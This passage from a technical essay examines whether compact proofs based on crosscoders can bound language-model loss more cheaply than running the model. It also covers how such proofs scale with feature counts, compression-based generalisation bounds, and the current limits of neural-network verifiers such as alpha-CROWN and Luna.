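Crosscoders also describe later layers less well. In the TinyStories model, the share of performance they recover falls from above 90% to 13% over only four layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* measures this share separately for each layer, against the loss from removing that layer's perceptron, so the fall doesn't come from errors building up across layers. It may partly reflect the measure itself, since the same error looks larger if removing the layer does little harm. Even so, a proof would start with larger errors in the later layers, in addition to any carried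 over from earlier ones.

### How many features a proof can afford

A crosscoder proof bounds a model's loss on a fixed dataset, so the alternative is to run the model on that dataset. With D tokens, P weights and F features, running the model takes about D × P operations and checking every pair of features takes about F² × P, so the proof can take less computation only if F² is well below D.

Filan and Gross tried to compare the two terms during their interview but left the calculation to listeners. Gross said that the crosscoder might save no computation, which he admitted would be slightly embarrassing.

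The full expression in Gross and Agrawal's *Measuring Nonlinear Feature Interactions in Sparse Crosscoders* (2025) also has a term for reading the data, which is about (v + k)d operations per token, where k is now the number of active features. With v = 50,000, d = 4,096 and k = 100, this is about 2 × 10⁸ operations, or 2% of a forward pass through a ten-billion-weight model. The saving therefore cannot exceed a factor of about 50, however few features there are. Gross and Agrawal point out that the term shrinks to about k(v + d) if the crosscoder also learns to reproduce the token inputs and output scores directly, which raises the limit to about 1,800.

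The table assumes 10¹³ tokens of data and ignores constant factors.

| Features | Pair check compared with running the data | Saving with the full data term | Saving with the shorter data term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 47-fold | 650-fold |
| 1 million | 10% | 8-fold | 10-fold |
| 3.2 million | about 100% | None | None |
| 10 million | 1,000% | None | None |

These figures assume that the proof checks every pair, that each check takes a full forward pass, and that no larger groups of features need to be checked. Counting each pair once instead of twice would halve the work. The figures also leave out storage. Recording which 100 of a million features are active for each token, with 16-bit strengths, takes about 380 bytes per token, or nearly 4 petabytes for the whole dataset, compared with about 20 terabytes for the text itself.

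Real feature counts are hard to fit within this limit. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes cross-layer transcoders, which are closely related to crosscoders, for the smallest version of GPT-2. The transcoders have 589,824 features and were trained on 100 million tokens. Checking every pair of features would take about 3,500 times as much computation as running GPT-2 on those tokens, so the dataset would need more than 3 × 10¹¹ tokens before the proof took less computation than running the model on all of them.

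The TinyStories crosscoder has 1,536 features, which makes 2.4 million ordered pairs, and its training set contains 2.1 million stories. At this size, the pair check takes little more computation than running the model on one token of each story. But the data term alone takes about 38 million operations per token, assuming a vocabulary of 50,000, which is more than the model's nominal 33 million weights. A saving is possible only with the shorter data term, and the error terms still make the bound on the whole model vacuous. Adding features should reduce those errors, but the pair check grows with the square of the number of features.

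Whether the saving grows or shrinks with model size depends on how many features a larger model needs. Developers often train with about 20 tokens per weight, so the number of tokens D grows in proportion to the number of weights P. The largest number of features F for which the proof takes no more compute than running every input then grows only with the square root of P. That limit is about 450,000 features for a ten-billion-weight model trained on 2 × 10¹¹ tokens, and 4.5 million for a model a hundred times larger. If the number of features a model needs grows in proportion to its weights, the saving shrinks as the model grows. If it grows in proportion to the length of the model's vectors, the saving stays the same, or grows if the model also gets deeper. Nobody has established which is closer to the truth.

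The number of checks won't necessarily grow as F², and Gross hoped that better understanding would bring it far below that. *Interactions between crosscoder features* examines an attention layer in which most pairs of features hardly interact, so a proof might handle a few strong pairs individually and dismiss the rest as a group. It would still need a quick way to confirm that the rest are weak.

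Longer inputs don't increase the saving from a crosscoder proof the way they do for proofs about number tasks. The checker needs a list of active features for every token, so the proof can't cover texts that aren't in the dataset. An exponential saving would require grouping texts that the model treats alike, which this procedure doesn't yet do.

### Signs that larger models are no harder

Some measurements don't get worse as models grow. The trade-off between concentration and reconstruction in *Interactions between crosscoder features* was similar for smaller and larger language models, and it also held for crosscoders with up to eight times as many features as the model's vectors have entries. This is encouraging for single layers, but we can infer little from it about a bound on the whole model, which also depends on depth. Another caveat, given in the paper, is that TinyStories models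 have unusually interpretable neurons.

A mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3 uses only some of its weights for each token. This shortens enumeration and the pair check by the same factor, so it doesn't change the balance between F² and D. Gross thought that using fewer weights per token might make compact proofs easier than for ordinary models of the same full size, but the choice of experts also creates new cases. A model that picked one of 64 experts in each of 30 layers would have about 10⁵⁴ possible routes. Near a tie between two experts, a tiny error can switch the token to different weights, so the output can jump by more than any single stretch factor allows.

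Generalisation bounds for language models do improve with size. They limit how much worse a model can do on new text than on its training data, and many of them rely on compression. Suppose a coding scheme fixed before training can describe the model in C bits. There are then about 2ᶜ models it could have described. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each of them and adding up the chances of error gives

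loss on new data ≤ loss on training data + B √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where m is the number of independent training examples and the loss lies between 0 and B.

At 20 tokens and 4 bits per weight, C/m is 0.2 if we treat tokens as independent, and the square-root term is about 0.26. B is around 11, the loss from guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens, so the bound allows the loss to rise by 2.8, nearly the entire training loss of a GPT-2-sized model. A simple bound like this stays equally loose as the model grows, because C and m grow in proportion.

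*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) obtained the first useful bounds of this kind, for models of up to about 800 million weights, and found that the bounds were better for larger models. It counted whole documents as examples, which keeps m small. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), such bounds required heavy changes to training, and the resulting models wrote poor text. Counting tokens instead gives far more examples, but the proof must then account for each token's dependence on the ones before it.

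*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed range B with a bound that accounts for how much the loss varies. The certified gap then depends on the number of weights per token, the variance of the loss, and the error from storing the weights with few bits. As models and their data grow together, the number of weights per token stays constant and the other two fall, so the bound tightens. *Requential Coding* (2026) improved on this with a better compression method. The compressed size per weight falls as a power of model size, and if that trend continued indefinitely, the certified gap would approach zero.

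These guarantees hold with high probability over the random draw of the training data, and they concern average loss on text from the same source. Computing them also requires running the model to measure its training loss. A fresh random sample would usually give a tighter estimate of the same average with much less work.

The results suggest that larger models contain more regularity per weight, which a compact proof would need. But a short encoding of the weights does not necessarily help to bound the model's behaviour. If a compact proof could bound the training loss without running the model, a generalisation bound could extend the result to new text.

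### What verifiers can handle now

Standard verifiers are still far from handling language models. They take a box of possible inputs and compute limits on the outputs. The top two tools in the last two editions of VNN-COMP, the field's competition, rely on α-CROWN, a method LeCates and Wu (2026) describe in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*. It replaces each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative with two straight lines, one never above the function and one never below it. Any slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line through the origin, and the program adjusts the slopes to tighten the final limits.

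If a unit's input can range from −2 to 3, the upper line rises from 0 to 3 and is 1.2 too high at an input of 0. Such gaps widen the ranges for the next layer, so more of its units may have an uncertain sign. LeCates and Wu made the method faster and often tighter in their program, Luna. Luna supports convolutions and ReLUs but not softmax, so it can't yet process a transformer's attention layers.

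Certificates do exist for larger models, but they cover less:

| Network | Weights | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Largest of twenty numbers, trained | 8,832 | Average accuracy over 10³⁶ sequences |
| Sudoku checker, written by a language model | 177,878 | Every filled grid |
| Somani's rebuilt quotation-mark circuit | Part of a GPT-2-sized model | 1,280 prompts |
| Language model in whole-number arithmetic | 32 billion | One run at a time, with a tiny chance of error |

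In 2025 Gross told Filan that we shouldn't expect compact proofs of models as companies deploy them, because the bounds would become vacuous before the proofs became short. He was more hopeful about high-stakes uses where people would be willing to change a model to match a partial explanation of it. He saw no fundamental obstacle there, though he expected the work to be very difficult.

The results from 2026 fit this judgement. Somani had to rebuild and retrain part of his model, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified networks that a language model had written to be simple. *Interactions between crosscoder features* left its language model unchanged and got no useful bound for the model as a whole. Its researchers expect better decompositions to help, but these would generally make the proofs longer.

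AI systems that write proofs could remove a different obstacle, the human work that each new kind of network requires. Gross and colleagues chose such a simple task partly because even a small verification project takes a lot of work. The Topos Institute slides listed automated proof-writing and automated interpretability among the steps towards larger models. AI systems have since become much better at proving theorems, which makes it more plausible that someone will find a short proof if one exists. But if the shortest useful proof for a deployed model takes about as long to check as running the model on the data, a better prover can't find a shorter one unless someone changes the model.
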